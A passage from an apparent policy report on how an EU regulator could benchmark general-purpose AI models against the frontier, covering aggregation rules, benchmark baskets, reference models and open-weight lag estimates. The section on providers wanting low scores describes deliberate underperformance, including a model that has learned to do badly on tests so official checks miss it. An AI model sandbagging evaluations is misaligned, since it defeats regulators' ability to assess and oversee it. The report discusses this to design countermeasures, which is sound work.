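None of these percentages measures whether the smaller dimensions separate the best models from each other. The closest evidence is Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which examined the 39 benchmarks then in the ECI. One "General Capability" dimension dominated. Anthropic's Claude models stood out on the main remaining dimension, so Epoch called it "Claudiness". This fits the earlier finding that some Claude models do better on coding than a single ability estimate predicts. Claude models are among the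 strongest available, so this dimension distinguishes between leading developers. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) similarly found that a few skills explain most of the variation in performance, but that models differ substantially in which of those skills they are strong in.

### A version of the index with four abilities

Multidimensional IRT estimates several abilities for each model instead of one. With four abilities, the expected score, before any allowance for guessing, is

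$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 + a_3\theta_3 + a_4\theta_4 - d)}},$$

where the $\theta$s are the model's abilities, each $a$ is how much the benchmark draws on that ability, and $d$ is the benchmark's difficulty. Because the abilities are added together, a model can make up for a weak ability with a strong one within a single benchmark.

A version of the ECI from August 2026 uses four abilities, which correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long tasks with tools, and older question-and-answer tests. It predicted held-out scores much better than a version with one ability. Some of that improvement probably has little to do with differences between models, because the data also included scores from groups of people. People find the abstract puzzles easy and the science questions hard, while many models show the opposite pattern, and a single ability can't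 fit both.

The four abilities are also difficult to identify. The average test-taker had about six scores, and without further assumptions, repeated runs found different sets of abilities. The runs agreed only after the builders assumed that experts are at least as good as non-experts at everything and that each new model in a family tends to improve on the last. The second assumption is reasonable for forecasting but awkward in a legal test, because a provider could object that the Commission had partly assumed its new model's ability based on its older models. Nobody had run the frontier models on the tests that best define the question-and-answer ability, so comparing them on that ability depends mostly on these assumptions.

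### Strong correlations and different leaders

Benchmarks can correlate strongly across all models and hardly at all among the best ones. Statisticians call this *range restriction*. Here is an invented example with six models and two benchmarks:

| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| G | 10 | 10 |
| J | 30 | 30 |
| K | 50 | 50 |
| L | 80 | 90 |
| M | 85 | 85 |
| N | 90 | 80 |

Across all six models, the correlation between mathematics and programming scores is 0.98 and PC1 explains 99% of the variance. The 99% mostly reflects the undisputed gap between G, J and K and the other three models. Among L, M and N, however, the correlation is −1, so the models that are better at mathematics are worse at programming. PC1 gives these three models exactly the same score. If M were the reference model, L and N would both match it on PC1, but neither would match it on both benchmarks.

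Similarly, in the 33-model table, MMLU-Pro and MATH-level-5 scores have a correlation of 0.59, or 0.79 without Llama 2 7B's suspect entry. Among the six models with the highest PC1 scores, the correlation is −0.03.

Six models are too few to show that the two skills are unrelated among the top models, since a true correlation of 0.7 could easily produce this result by chance. Choosing the six by total score also lowers the correlation, because a model that is weak on one benchmark is included only if it is strong on others. A regulator who selects "the most advanced" models by an overall score would lower the correlation in the same way.

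Noise also matters more when the range of scores is narrow. The top six models are within 7.4 points of each other on MMLU-Pro, so small errors could reorder them. Low correlation among top models could therefore mean that they have different strengths or that the benchmark no longer separates them. A repeated pattern helps to distinguish the two, because a developer's models wouldn't keep doing well on the same kinds of benchmark by luck, so Epoch's finding about Claude models is better evidence of real differences.

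Comparing models released years apart exaggerates correlations in the same way, because such models differ on almost any task. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* cites FrontierMath and METR's task-length measurements as benchmarks that correlate highly even though current models differ on them.

Range restriction may also help explain why studies disagree about whether simpler or more general benchmarks predict results on agent benchmarks, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. Ruan and colleagues predicted results on two collections of agent tasks from simpler benchmarks, and predicted GPT-4's performance using only models weaker than GPT-3.5. *APTBench* (2025) found that scores on general benchmarks poorly predicted scores on agent benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench. Its models were close together on the general benchmarks and much further apart on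 the agent tasks. Another possible explanation is that extra training changed the models' order, since *APTBench* took the general scores from base versions and the agent scores from versions trained to follow instructions.

The late-2026 results suggest that today's leading models differ, since none led on every benchmark. Four benchmarks can't show how many separate abilities explain these differences, but an average score that hides them would be hard to defend for comparing the leading models.

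### Why scores might move together without one ability

Benchmark scores could move together even if models have no single general capability, because the scores may all depend on factors such as a model's size, its training data or its developers' aims. Similarly, towns with more dentists usually have more bakeries, because both depend on population. A table of shops and services by town would have a strong first principal component, but it would mostly reflect population.

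In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor had a correlation of 0.54 with the number of parameters, so size accounts for about 29% of its variation. Kearns argues that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for size, but the thesis's own results only partly support this. After Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicts, the average correlation between puzzle sets fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. On the stretched scale, the dominant factor split into three whether or not the analysis adjusted for size.

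Shared training aims are harder to measure. Most developers train on similar text, then work on the same commercially useful skills and report many of the same benchmarks. If they all improve mathematics and coding in the same year, scores on the two will correlate even if progress in one does nothing for the other. Burnell and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting the next word, which suggests that training can separate abilities.

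For an ordinary candidate, the cause of the correlation between benchmark scores may not matter, since the correlation can help show whether a model matches the frontier either way. But if the correlation comes from developers' common habits, it will hold only while they keep those habits. If a company built a model mainly for hacking, its hacking score could be far higher than its other scores would suggest, and data on generalist models would give the Commission little warning of this.

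### What each answer means for the rules

| Rule | If there is one general capability | If there are several |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average or PC1 | The basket and weights matter little, and more benchmarks mean less noise | The weights decide which abilities count, and a strong specialist can fall below the cut-off |
| Ability estimate | Missing scores do little harm, because any benchmark of suitable difficulty measures the same ability | The estimate depends on which benchmarks the model took, and estimating each ability separately requires many more scores |
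| Counting rule | When two models each win some benchmarks, the split is mostly noise, so requiring a match on every benchmark would wrongly exclude equals | The split is informative, and the regulator should count abilities so that five tests of one ability don't count five times |
| Pareto dominance | Incomparable models are probably about equally capable | Incomparable models may have different strengths, and several can be "most advanced" at once |
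| Overall judgment | Officials could rely mainly on one good score | Officials have to explain which abilities matter and why |

The evidence supports using a single score to rule out models that are far from the frontier, except when a model has an outstanding result in one dangerous area. Llama 3 8B, for example, would not count as a frontier model under any plausible view of its separate abilities.

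The right-hand column is safer for models near the cut-off. Hobbhahn and colleagues argue that underlying capability values seem to be "fairly independent from the benchmarks used", and the stable rankings across their whole table support that. But which models matched GPT-4o changed with the basket. Each time a regulator updated the basket, it could check how far to trust a single score by recalculating the correlations for recent, leading models only. It would need scores for more than a handful of models, on benchmarks hard enough to separate them.

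## Who chooses the benchmarks and the weights

Because the leading models have different strengths, whoever picks the benchmarks and the weights can often determine which model comes first, and sometimes which models match the frontier. A provider contesting the presumption, a Commission official and a company running a leaderboard could each, in good faith, make a reasonable case for different benchmarks and weights.

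### How far the choice moves the result

In *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), Dehghani, Tay and colleagues measured how the choice of tasks affects model rankings. They took the scores of more than 55 models on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks, and recomputed the average for each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks. Six models came first in at least one set, and almost 60 of the 70 rankings differed in their top three.

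In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) ran a similar test on 4,576 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking by average score on six benchmarks. They drew 10,000 sets of weights at random. When all possible weightings were equally likely, the leader changed in 38% of the draws, and 23 different models came first at least once. When the weights stayed close to equal, the leader still changed in 12% of the draws. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st in mathematics.

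The choice of benchmarks affected the ranking even more than the weights did. The best selection of four of the six benchmarks gave a ranking with a Kendall's tau of 0.943 against the full ranking, and the worst gave 0.764. Dropping only MMLU-Pro gave a tau of 0.946, but the top model fell to fourth. MMLU-Pro orders the models almost exactly as one of the other benchmarks does, so the average counted nearly the same result twice.

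These models are not the 2026 frontier, and first place is easier to lose in a field of thousands than in a field of ten. But the problem isn't limited to crowded fields. In a subset of 188 well-known models, those that did better on mathematics tended to do worse on MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, with a correlation of −0.64. Sha and Zhao prove that when two standardised scores have a correlation of $\rho$, no average with positive weights can have a correlation above

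$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

with both of them. Here the limit is 0.42, so no choice of weights produces a number that represents both skills well.

Someone can also give more weight to what a benchmark measures by adding a similar benchmark to the basket. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, tested this on developers' reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. Listing a benchmark more than once moved models by an average of 1.95 places when every entry had equal weight. Lin and Lin then compared the benchmarks' written descriptions and gave less weight to those that closely resembled others. If two benchmarks have a similarity of $k$, between 0 and 1, and neither resembles any other, each gets a weight of $1/(1+k)$. Two identical benchmarks then count as one, and two with a similarity of 0.5 together count as 1.33. This reduced the average movement to 0.63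 places.

The remedy did not make the rankings noticeably better at predicting results on benchmarks that Lin and Lin had left out. It would be useful to a regulator because nobody could gain much by adding redundant benchmarks. But it relies on descriptions of the benchmarks, and two tests with similar descriptions can measure different things.

Someone also has to choose how to run the benchmarks. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) found that which model tops a multiple-choice leaderboard depends on a configuration choice that testers rarely report. In an extreme case, *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) ranked six small Norwegian-language models under two defensible set-ups and got nearly opposite orders, with 12 of the 15 pairs of models switching places (Kendall's tau of −0.6). The set-ups differed in rescaling, averaging, question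 format and metric, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered most.

### One index over a summer

A basket of benchmarks can change quickly, even when its owner has good reasons for every change. On 16 June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1 of its Intelligence Index, which shifted weight towards tasks that models carry out with tools. Three more versions followed by early September.

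| Version | Main changes | Top of the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1, 6 August | New models to grade the answers, and an updated edition of one test | Claude Opus 5, at 63 |
| 4.2, 4 September | AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf in, GPQA Diamond out | Claude Fable 5.1, then GPT-6 Astra |
| 4.3, days later | A harder Terminal-Bench, and AutomationBench-AA in place of a banking test | Fable 5.1 and Astra, both at 53 |

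Version 4.3 put 45% of its weight on tests, or editions of tests, that had not been in the index a month earlier. Opus 5 scored 51, 12 points lower than in August. If a law had set the cut-off at 60 index points, Opus 5 would have qualified in August and no model would have qualified in September.

Opus 5 also fell from first to third, but because two newer models had passed it. The case of Fable 5.1 and Astra is closer to a change of order caused by the index itself. Fable 5.1 led on version 4.2, and the two models tied on version 4.3. If Fable 5.1 were the reference model and the rule allowed no margin, the new version could have brought Astra into the class. However, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.2 without stating the size of the lead or the models' reasoning settings, so the two may already have been nearly level. The published scores and settings are too sparse to show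 that any two models swapped places.

Small changes can matter too. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the grading models and updated one test for version 4.1.1, most models moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. On version 4.3, first and third place were only two points apart.

The tie at 53 also depends on the choice of weights. According to Artificial Analysis, Astra leads on work done through typed commands and Fable 5.1 leads on long business projects, so anyone who thinks the business projects matter more has a reason to rank Fable 5.1 first.

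### Ranks and Arrow's theorem

One response is to combine the benchmarks' rankings instead of their scores. Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, illustrate the case for this with three systems and six tasks, where lower numbers are better. The plain average orders the systems A, B, C. One task has scores from 10 to 15 and another has scores from 0.01 to 0.03, so the first has far more influence on the average. Averaging ranks gives the opposite order, C, B, A, and so does the plain average if the task with the large numbers is left out.

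Colombo and colleagues' ideal method is the *Kemeny consensus*, the order that disagrees with the benchmarks' own rankings on the fewest pairs of models. Finding it takes too long when there are many models, so they approximate it with a method equivalent to averaging each model's ranks across the benchmarks. In a simulation with 20 systems and 20 tasks, they reversed the true order on some tasks. Reversing two to five tasks, depending on how clearly the systems differed, made the ranking by average score badly wrong. Their best rank method became that wrong only after 10 or 11 tasks were reversed.

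Ranks limit the damage from one bad benchmark, but they make each result depend on which other models are in the field. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that rules based only on rankings cannot avoid every problem of this kind. His theorem concerns voters who rank candidates, but it applies equally to benchmarks that rank models. A good rule would meet four conditions:

- It always produces a complete and consistent order, however the benchmarks rank the models.
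- If every benchmark puts one model above another, the overall order does too.
- The order of two models depends only on how the benchmarks order those two.
- No single benchmark always decides the result.

With three or more models, no rule can meet all four. The mean of ranks lets a third model affect the order of the other two, as this invented example shows:

| | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
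| Science | 80 | 75 | 60 |
| Mathematics | 75 | 70 | 60 |
| Programming | 70 | 65 | 50 |
| Office tasks | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| Translation | 45 | 55 | 50 |
| Mean rank before Gamma's release | 1.4 | 1.6 | |
| Mean rank after Gamma's release | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Average score | 64 | 65 | 55 |

Alpha is ahead of Beta until another company releases Gamma. Gamma scores below Beta on every benchmark but above Alpha on the two where Alpha is weak, so Alpha falls to third place on both. If Beta were the reference model, Gamma's release would take Alpha out of the class.

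Several rules avoid this reversal, each at a price:

| Rule | Price |
|---|---|
| Average of raw scores with fixed weights | Somebody has to decide how many points on one benchmark are worth a point on another |
| Ability estimate or PC1 with frozen parameters | The parameters go out of date, and each recalibration can reverse models |
| Count of benchmarks against one reference model | Comparisons can go in a circle, so the rule may give no overall order |
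| Pareto dominance | Many pairs of models remain unranked |
| One benchmark that decides everything | The rule ignores every other capability |

The Kemeny consensus would keep Alpha first here, because Alpha beats each of the others on three of the five benchmarks. It can still reverse the order of two models when the pairwise results form a cycle, with one model beating a second on most benchmarks, the second beating a third, and the third beating the first.

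Counting against a reference model has the smallest drawback for a legal purpose. A leaderboard needs a complete ranking, but the AI Act needs only a yes or no for each candidate, so circular comparisons matter less once somebody has chosen the reference.

### Criteria for the basket

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose five criteria that a benchmark should meet. These are rules of thumb, and whoever selects the benchmarks still makes the final decision.

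| Criterion | Suggested test | Difficulty at the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | More than 100 citations, for example, or use in developers' own comparisons | New, harder benchmarks have few citations, and developers influence which ones are in common use |
| General | It measures general capabilities or adds skills that the other benchmarks miss | Names are a poor guide to overlap |
| Unsaturated | The three most capable models are not all within one percentage point of the maximum | Somebody must already know which three models are most capable |
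| Public | Providers can get every question and run the test themselves | Developers can train on the questions |
| Affordable | It costs no more than about $1,000 and takes one skilled person no more than three days | Expensive tests need a subset, and somebody has to pick it |

Whether GPQA Diamond counts as saturated depends on the test used. Artificial Analysis considered it saturated and dropped it for that reason. But the best score, Astra's 96.3%, is more than three points below the maximum, so the benchmark would not count as saturated under the one-point test. Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator lower the maximum to allow for faulty questions, and the benchmark could then count as saturated.

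The criterion of public access conflicts with changes at Artificial Analysis, which raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 20% to 45% over versions 4.2 and 4.3 to make gaming harder. The study also allows hidden test sets, and a regulator could use both kinds. Providers would assess themselves on the public questions, and officials would check a sample of models on hidden questions of the same type. A large gap between the public and hidden scores, in either direction, would justify a closer look.

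The cost of testing may be easier to control. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) uses an algorithm to choose each question based on how the model did on earlier ones, as some computerised exams do. On MMLU, this method predicted results on a related benchmark better than random selection did, using a fiftieth as many questions. The tests used relatively small models during training, so the saving might be different at the frontier. Someone still has to choose the pool of questions, and a provider could object that its model and the reference model had answered different ones.

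### Providers who want a low score

A provider that wants to keep its model out of the class has to lower its scores much more under some rules than under others. For example, a candidate might score 80 on each of ten benchmarks where the reference model scores 75.

| Rule | Smallest loss that takes the candidate out of the class |
|---|---|
| Match on every benchmark | Just over 5 points on one benchmark |
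| Match on at least five | Just over 5 points on six benchmarks |
| Match on at least one | Just over 5 points on all ten |
| Arithmetic mean | Just over 50 points in total |
| Geometric mean | Just over 38 points, if all on one benchmark |
| Mean of ranks | One bad result if at least nine other models finish between the two; otherwise more |

The "every benchmark" rule is the easiest to exploit, since a small shortfall on one benchmark could pass for noise. A single failure large enough to change the arithmetic mean would be hard to miss. But a model that does slightly worse on everything avoids a finding under every rule in the table and looks like a slightly weaker model. The aggregation rule can make deliberate underperformance harder, but only the testing procedure can detect it.

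The strongest countermeasure that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose is letting the authority's own results override the provider's, because it doesn't depend on the provider's honesty. It works against a provider that tests a capable model half-heartedly, but it fails if the model has learned to do badly on the tests, since the authority would get the same low scores.

The proposal relies on statistical analysis and whistleblowers to catch providers that break its ban on training on the test questions. An analyst could look for models that answer hard questions but fail easy ones, which is very unlikely under item response theory. The other deterrent is reputational damage, which works only if customers see the low scores. A provider could advertise good results while sending the Commission poor ones, so officials should compare the notification with the provider's marketing.

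### Ways to discipline the choice

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that a multidisciplinary expert group recommend benchmarks and create new ones where necessary. Experts would notice overlap and faulty questions that officials might miss. But they would still make value judgments, and many of the people who know the benchmarks best built them or work for providers. One safeguard is to judge a test before seeing which models do well on it. Qian and colleagues do this by checking whether a test set-up's scores rise during training, are clearly above chance and rank models consistently from one stage of training to the next. The Commission could adapt the last two checks to finished models by repeating the test runs.

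Fixing the benchmarks and weights in advance would prevent anyone from choosing them to suit a particular model. Artificial Analysis says that it held back changes to keep its index stable during major model launches, then decided that the frontier was moving too fast to wait. A regulator that did the same would raise suspicion that a new model had prompted the change. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updates every six months, which would avoid this if the dates were fixed. But the benchmarks would sometimes be out of date, and providers would have months to prepare for them.

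A published sensitivity analysis would show how much a finding depends on the weights. Some researchers already include one:

- *Automated Logging Is Language-Sensitive* (2026) tests how well models write code that records what a program does. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in every programming language tested under all 512 combined variants of the scoring weights. At least one weaker model ranked differently from one language to another, and that too held under every variant.
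- *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which scores how models adjust their register to a prompt, found the same top four under every rule it tried, while the order within the top three depended on the weights.

The same could be done for a legal finding. Models R and C, the two invented models whose scores cross, have averages of 72.5 and 68. If every division of the weight among the four benchmarks is equally likely, C reaches R's average in about 14% of cases. Allowing a margin of five points raises that to about 60%. The first figure would be a good reason to leave C out, and the second would show officials that their decision depended mainly on the margin. Officials would still have to decide which weights were reasonable, because a weighting that puts nearly everything on translation should not count as much as a balanced one.

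The Commission could also calculate several indices and act only when they agree. Requiring every index to place a model in the class favours providers, while requiring only one favours caution. The burden of proof is a principled basis for choosing between these rules. Above 10^25 operations, a provider would have to show that its model falls short on every index, and below that threshold the Commission would have to show that the model reaches the line on every index. With the seven rules applied to the 33-model table as the indices, the class would contain 16 models if all 33 had crossed the compute threshold, and five if none had.

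This would also make underperformance harder, because a provider above the threshold would have to fail every index. But agreement between indices is weaker evidence when they share benchmarks. The equal average and PC1 gave the same nine models from that table, but both used the same four tests. An index built from different benchmarks would be a better check, if its owner didn't change it partway through a case.

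## Which model sets the line

Once the benchmarks and their weights are chosen, an index gives each model a score, but someone still has to decide the lowest score that counts as matching the frontier. Article 3(64) ties that threshold to the capabilities of "the most advanced" models, in the plural. A regulator could set it at the score of one chosen reference model, at the score of the weakest model in an agreed leading group, at a set distance below the best score, or at the best score from a set number of months earlier.

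The 33-model table in Hobbhahn and colleagues shows how much the finding depends on which model sets the line. The study uses GPT-4o as of February 2025 as its example. The other lines below are new calculations from the same PC1 scores.

| How the regulator draws the line | Model at the line | PC1 cut-off | Models that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reference model | GPT-4o | 0.993 | 9 |
| One reference model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.779 | 6 |
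| One reference model | o1-preview | 2.792 | 2 |
| Weakest of the best models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.779 | 6 |
| The same group with Mistral added | Mistral Large | 0.942 | 10 |
| One point below the best model, o3-mini | None | 2.107 | 3 |
| Two points below o3-mini | None | 1.107 | 8 |
| Best score four months earlier | o1-preview | 2.792 | 2 |
| Best score six months earlier | GPT-4o | 0.993 | 9 |

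Depending on which plausible reference model sets the line, the class has between two and ten models. That range is proportionally wider than the one the seven aggregation rules produced with GPT-4o fixed as the reference.

A single reference model is the easiest line to explain and check, but the regulator has to name an exact version. Epoch AI gives the March 2023 version of GPT-4 an ECI of 126.0 and the June 2023 version 121.8. The regulator also has to be able to test the model again after changing the basket, but a developer can retire a closed model at any time. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, but those models usually trail the frontier.

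When a group sets the line, the question becomes which developers to include. Adding Mistral to the four developers in the table brings in four more models, only one of which is Mistral's.

A set distance needs no list of members, but it makes every provider's status depend on the best model. Suppose the rule admitted any model within five ECI points of the leader. On Epoch's figures, GPT-5.4 Pro (157.7) would have put the line at 152.7 in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 Pro (159.4) would have raised it to 154.4 in April. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.5, would have qualified in March but not in April, because OpenAI had released a new model. The distance is also arbitrary. In the 33-model table, Gemini 1.5 Pro falls outside the one-point line by 0.008, and Qwen2.5 72B falls inside the two-point line by 0.001.

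A line set by looking back a fixed number of months moves at the frontier's pace, but the frontier advances in steps. The difference between two and nine qualifying models in the last two rows of the table is entirely due to OpenAI's release of o1-preview in September 2024.

Whichever method the regulator uses, it must decide whether unreleased models count. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A company's internal model therefore probably cannot set the line, however capable it is. It is less clear whether a model available only to selected customers can set it.

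### Knowing the group before the line

The definition is circular because a model counts as one of the most advanced if it matches the most advanced models. The regulator therefore has to identify at least some of those models before it can draw the line. Ranking models by score does not determine how far down the ranking "most advanced" extends.

Hobbhahn and colleagues avoid the circularity by having the enforcement authority pick a model that it considers to be on the border of inclusion, for legal, policy and risk reasons. That model's score becomes the cut-off. Hobbhahn and colleagues call their own choice of GPT-4o arbitrary and say that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic. Neither is in the table, but using either would have shrunk the class drastically, since only two models remain even with the earlier o1-preview as the cut-off.

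Their answer to a moving frontier is an update every six months, covering four things:

- **Benchmarks.** The authority drops saturated tests and may add new ones.
- **Thresholds.** It moves the cut-off so that it falls between the least capable model in the leading group and the most capable model outside it.
- **Models.** Some models fall below the new line and may no longer count as having high-impact capabilities.
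- **Test instructions.** It revises how providers should run each benchmark, mainly for tests in which models use tools.

In theory a lower threshold could also bring models in, but the study considers that counter-intuitive while capabilities keep rising.

The threshold step works only if the authority reassesses which models are in the leading group. If it reused the existing class as that group, the weakest member would set the same line again, so the line would never rise and GPT-4o would still be the reference today.

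Any value between the two neighbouring models satisfies the study's description, so the authority can put the line where the gap is wide. On PC1, GPT-4o is only 0.051 above the next model, Mistral Large, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 0.442 above Gemini 1.5 Flash, the widest gap in the top half of the table. A line in the middle of that wider gap would still separate the two models despite considerable noise in the scores. However, the gap depends on which models had been released, and the next release could fill it.

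The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, avoids the starting judgment by using a mechanical definition. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) defines a frontier model as one with a higher estimated capability than any earlier model from the same country. That works for drawing a trend line, but it would be too narrow as a legal test, even without the split by country, because it counts only models that set a new record. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet would never have counted, because it scored below o1-preview, which had come out a month earlier.

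### How many months behind?

Several organisations have estimated how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer or its partners. These estimates show what a rule stated in months would involve, and they cover models for which the legal question actually arises. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, with 9.7 × 10^24 operations. That is just under the compute threshold, so whether V4 Pro belongs in the class depends on its capabilities or impact.

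Epoch's own estimate, from May 2026, uses the ECI. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest ECI and looked for the most recent date on which the overall leader was not significantly better. It refitted the index on many random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted the open model as having caught up with an older leader if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the refits. The average lag was four months, and the average gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Epoch's previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months and about 7 points.

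The 5% rule is lenient towards the follower. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, has an ECI of 151.6 (90% interval 148.4 to 159.3), below the 153.5 (150.8 to 161.4) of Gemini 3 Pro, which is five months older. But the intervals overlap so much that Kimi K2.6 probably meets the 5% rule. When Epoch required the follower's estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag grew from four months to six.

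The version that fits the legal test depends on who bears the burden of proof. The 5% rule is suitable when a provider contests the presumption, and the stricter version is suitable when the Commission designates a model.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for the British government. Its July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, measured only hacking skills. It compared DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with older closed models on two kinds of test. The first was 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. The second was a set of simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. The main network, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

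On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it, and V4 Pro did about as well as one released five months before it. On "The Last Ones", a long network attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI's headline estimate is a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. V4 Pro's lag on the long attack was larger than that. It did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the cyber frontier even when new. UK AISI gives the network results less weight because they come from fewer tests.

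CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, has evaluated Chinese models since 2025. That year it found that DeepSeek's models lagged the best American ones, according to NIST. In November 2025 it found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

CAISI used a more detailed method in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026. It fitted an item response theory (IRT) model to 35 models' results on individual questions from 16 benchmarks. The IRT model gives every question the same slope, so questions differ only in difficulty. CAISI gave equal weight to five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On the resulting scale, a model with a 400-point lead over another has ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5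 1,260. CAISI judged V4 Pro to be similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months older.

DeepSeek's benchmark results suggested a lag of about two months. Most of the disagreement with CAISI comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests, but it trailed by 14 to 17 points on a set of hacking challenges, on a visual-reasoning test and on PortBench, which asks models to rewrite programs in another language. The questions in the last two are not public. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, but it has a mandate to advance American leadership in AI, and outsiders cannot rerun the private tests.

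Two models have enough separate estimates to compare:

| Basis of the comparison | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own claims | About 2 months | 2 months or less, for coding only |
| Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index | No estimate | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI, short cyber tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| UK AISI, "The Last Ones" | More than 7 months | Just under 7 months |
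| CAISI, cyber | No estimate | About 4 months |
| CAISI, all domains | About 8 months | About 6 months |

yaroslavvb (2026) calculated the Artificial Analysis figure for GLM-5.2 in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal page that applies one version of the index to every model.

If the law's class included models up to six months behind the frontier, DeepSeek V4 Pro would qualify on its developer's results and on UK AISI's short tasks, but not on CAISI's overall estimate. GLM-5.2 would qualify on most of the measures and be close to the six-month limit on CAISI's measure.

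### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the differences reflect the models themselves. By CAISI's figures, GLM-5.2 is about two months closer to the frontier in hacking than overall, which a general index cannot show. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, is six to seven months behind the frontier on the Cyber ECI, so the choice of tests matters even within cybersecurity.

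Private tests seem to produce longer lags. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open models tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks, and warns that its own four-month estimate may be too low for that reason. Part of the effect could instead come from how the tests are run, because a tester who wants to keep questions secret may use an outside hosting company whose copy of an open model performs worse than the original. CAISI ran V4 Pro on servers it controlled, with the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond, so poor hosting probably doesn't explain the eight-month lag it found.

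The lag also depends on how it is defined. UK AISI and CAISI compare release dates, so the figure for a given model never changes. Epoch averages over every day in its window, and its lag grows while no new open model appears. The first model to pass a certain score probably had some luck, so any method that looks for that model has a selection effect. *How far behind are open models?* points out that this favours closed models if testers run more of them.

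After a sudden jump in the top score, a model can be only a few months behind the frontier but many points below it. On the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51, which matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. A rule based on months would have put GLM-5.2 near the frontier, while a rule allowing a gap of five index points would have left it well outside.

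Neither unit helps with a model that few people have tested. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the model's release. Its estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability rested on a single benchmark of 41 tasks and had a wider interval than the other models' estimates. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models, so a regulator could have concluded that it was clearly behind in hacking, but could hardly have said by how many months.

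### What a moving line does to providers

The European Commission compares a model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, which may be before the model exists. Suppose a provider had notified the Commission in December 2025 of a model that it expected to score 155 on the ECI. The planned model would have looked like a leader, because GPT-5.2 Pro, released that month, has a score of 154.2. But GPT-5.5 Pro was at 159.4 by late April 2026, so if the planned model had been released then with its expected score, it would have been more than four points behind.

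The provider would want the Commission to compare its forecast with a forecast of the frontier at release. That comparison is fairer in principle, but it adds a second uncertain number, and the provider would have an incentive to predict fast progress by its rivals. The Commission could accept a published trend instead of the provider's prediction.

Fixed six-monthly updates would make planning easier because providers would know the current line and when it would next change. But a provider slightly above the line in November might delay a release until January if it expected the threshold to rise. A provider that released a model just before an update could have the extra duties for only a few weeks, which would hardly justify setting up the required risk assessments.

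How a model already on the market can lose its classification depends on how it was classified. If the Commission designated it, the provider can ask for a reassessment, and a natural reason would be that a whole generation of models has overtaken it. If it was classified because of its training compute, the Commission's Guidelines describe no procedure for removing the classification as the model ages, and its compute total will never fall below 10^25.

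The study's idea that models drop out at an update fits the definition, which is relative. But a model that could help with a cyberattack last year can still do so now. It adds less harm once better models exist, because an attacker could use one of those instead and defenders can use better tools. That argument is weaker for open-weight models. Developers of closed models can monitor users, block them or withdraw the model, but UK AISI notes that nobody can recall an open-weight release or keep its safeguards in place. An overtaken open model may still be the most capable one that an attacker can run without being monitored.

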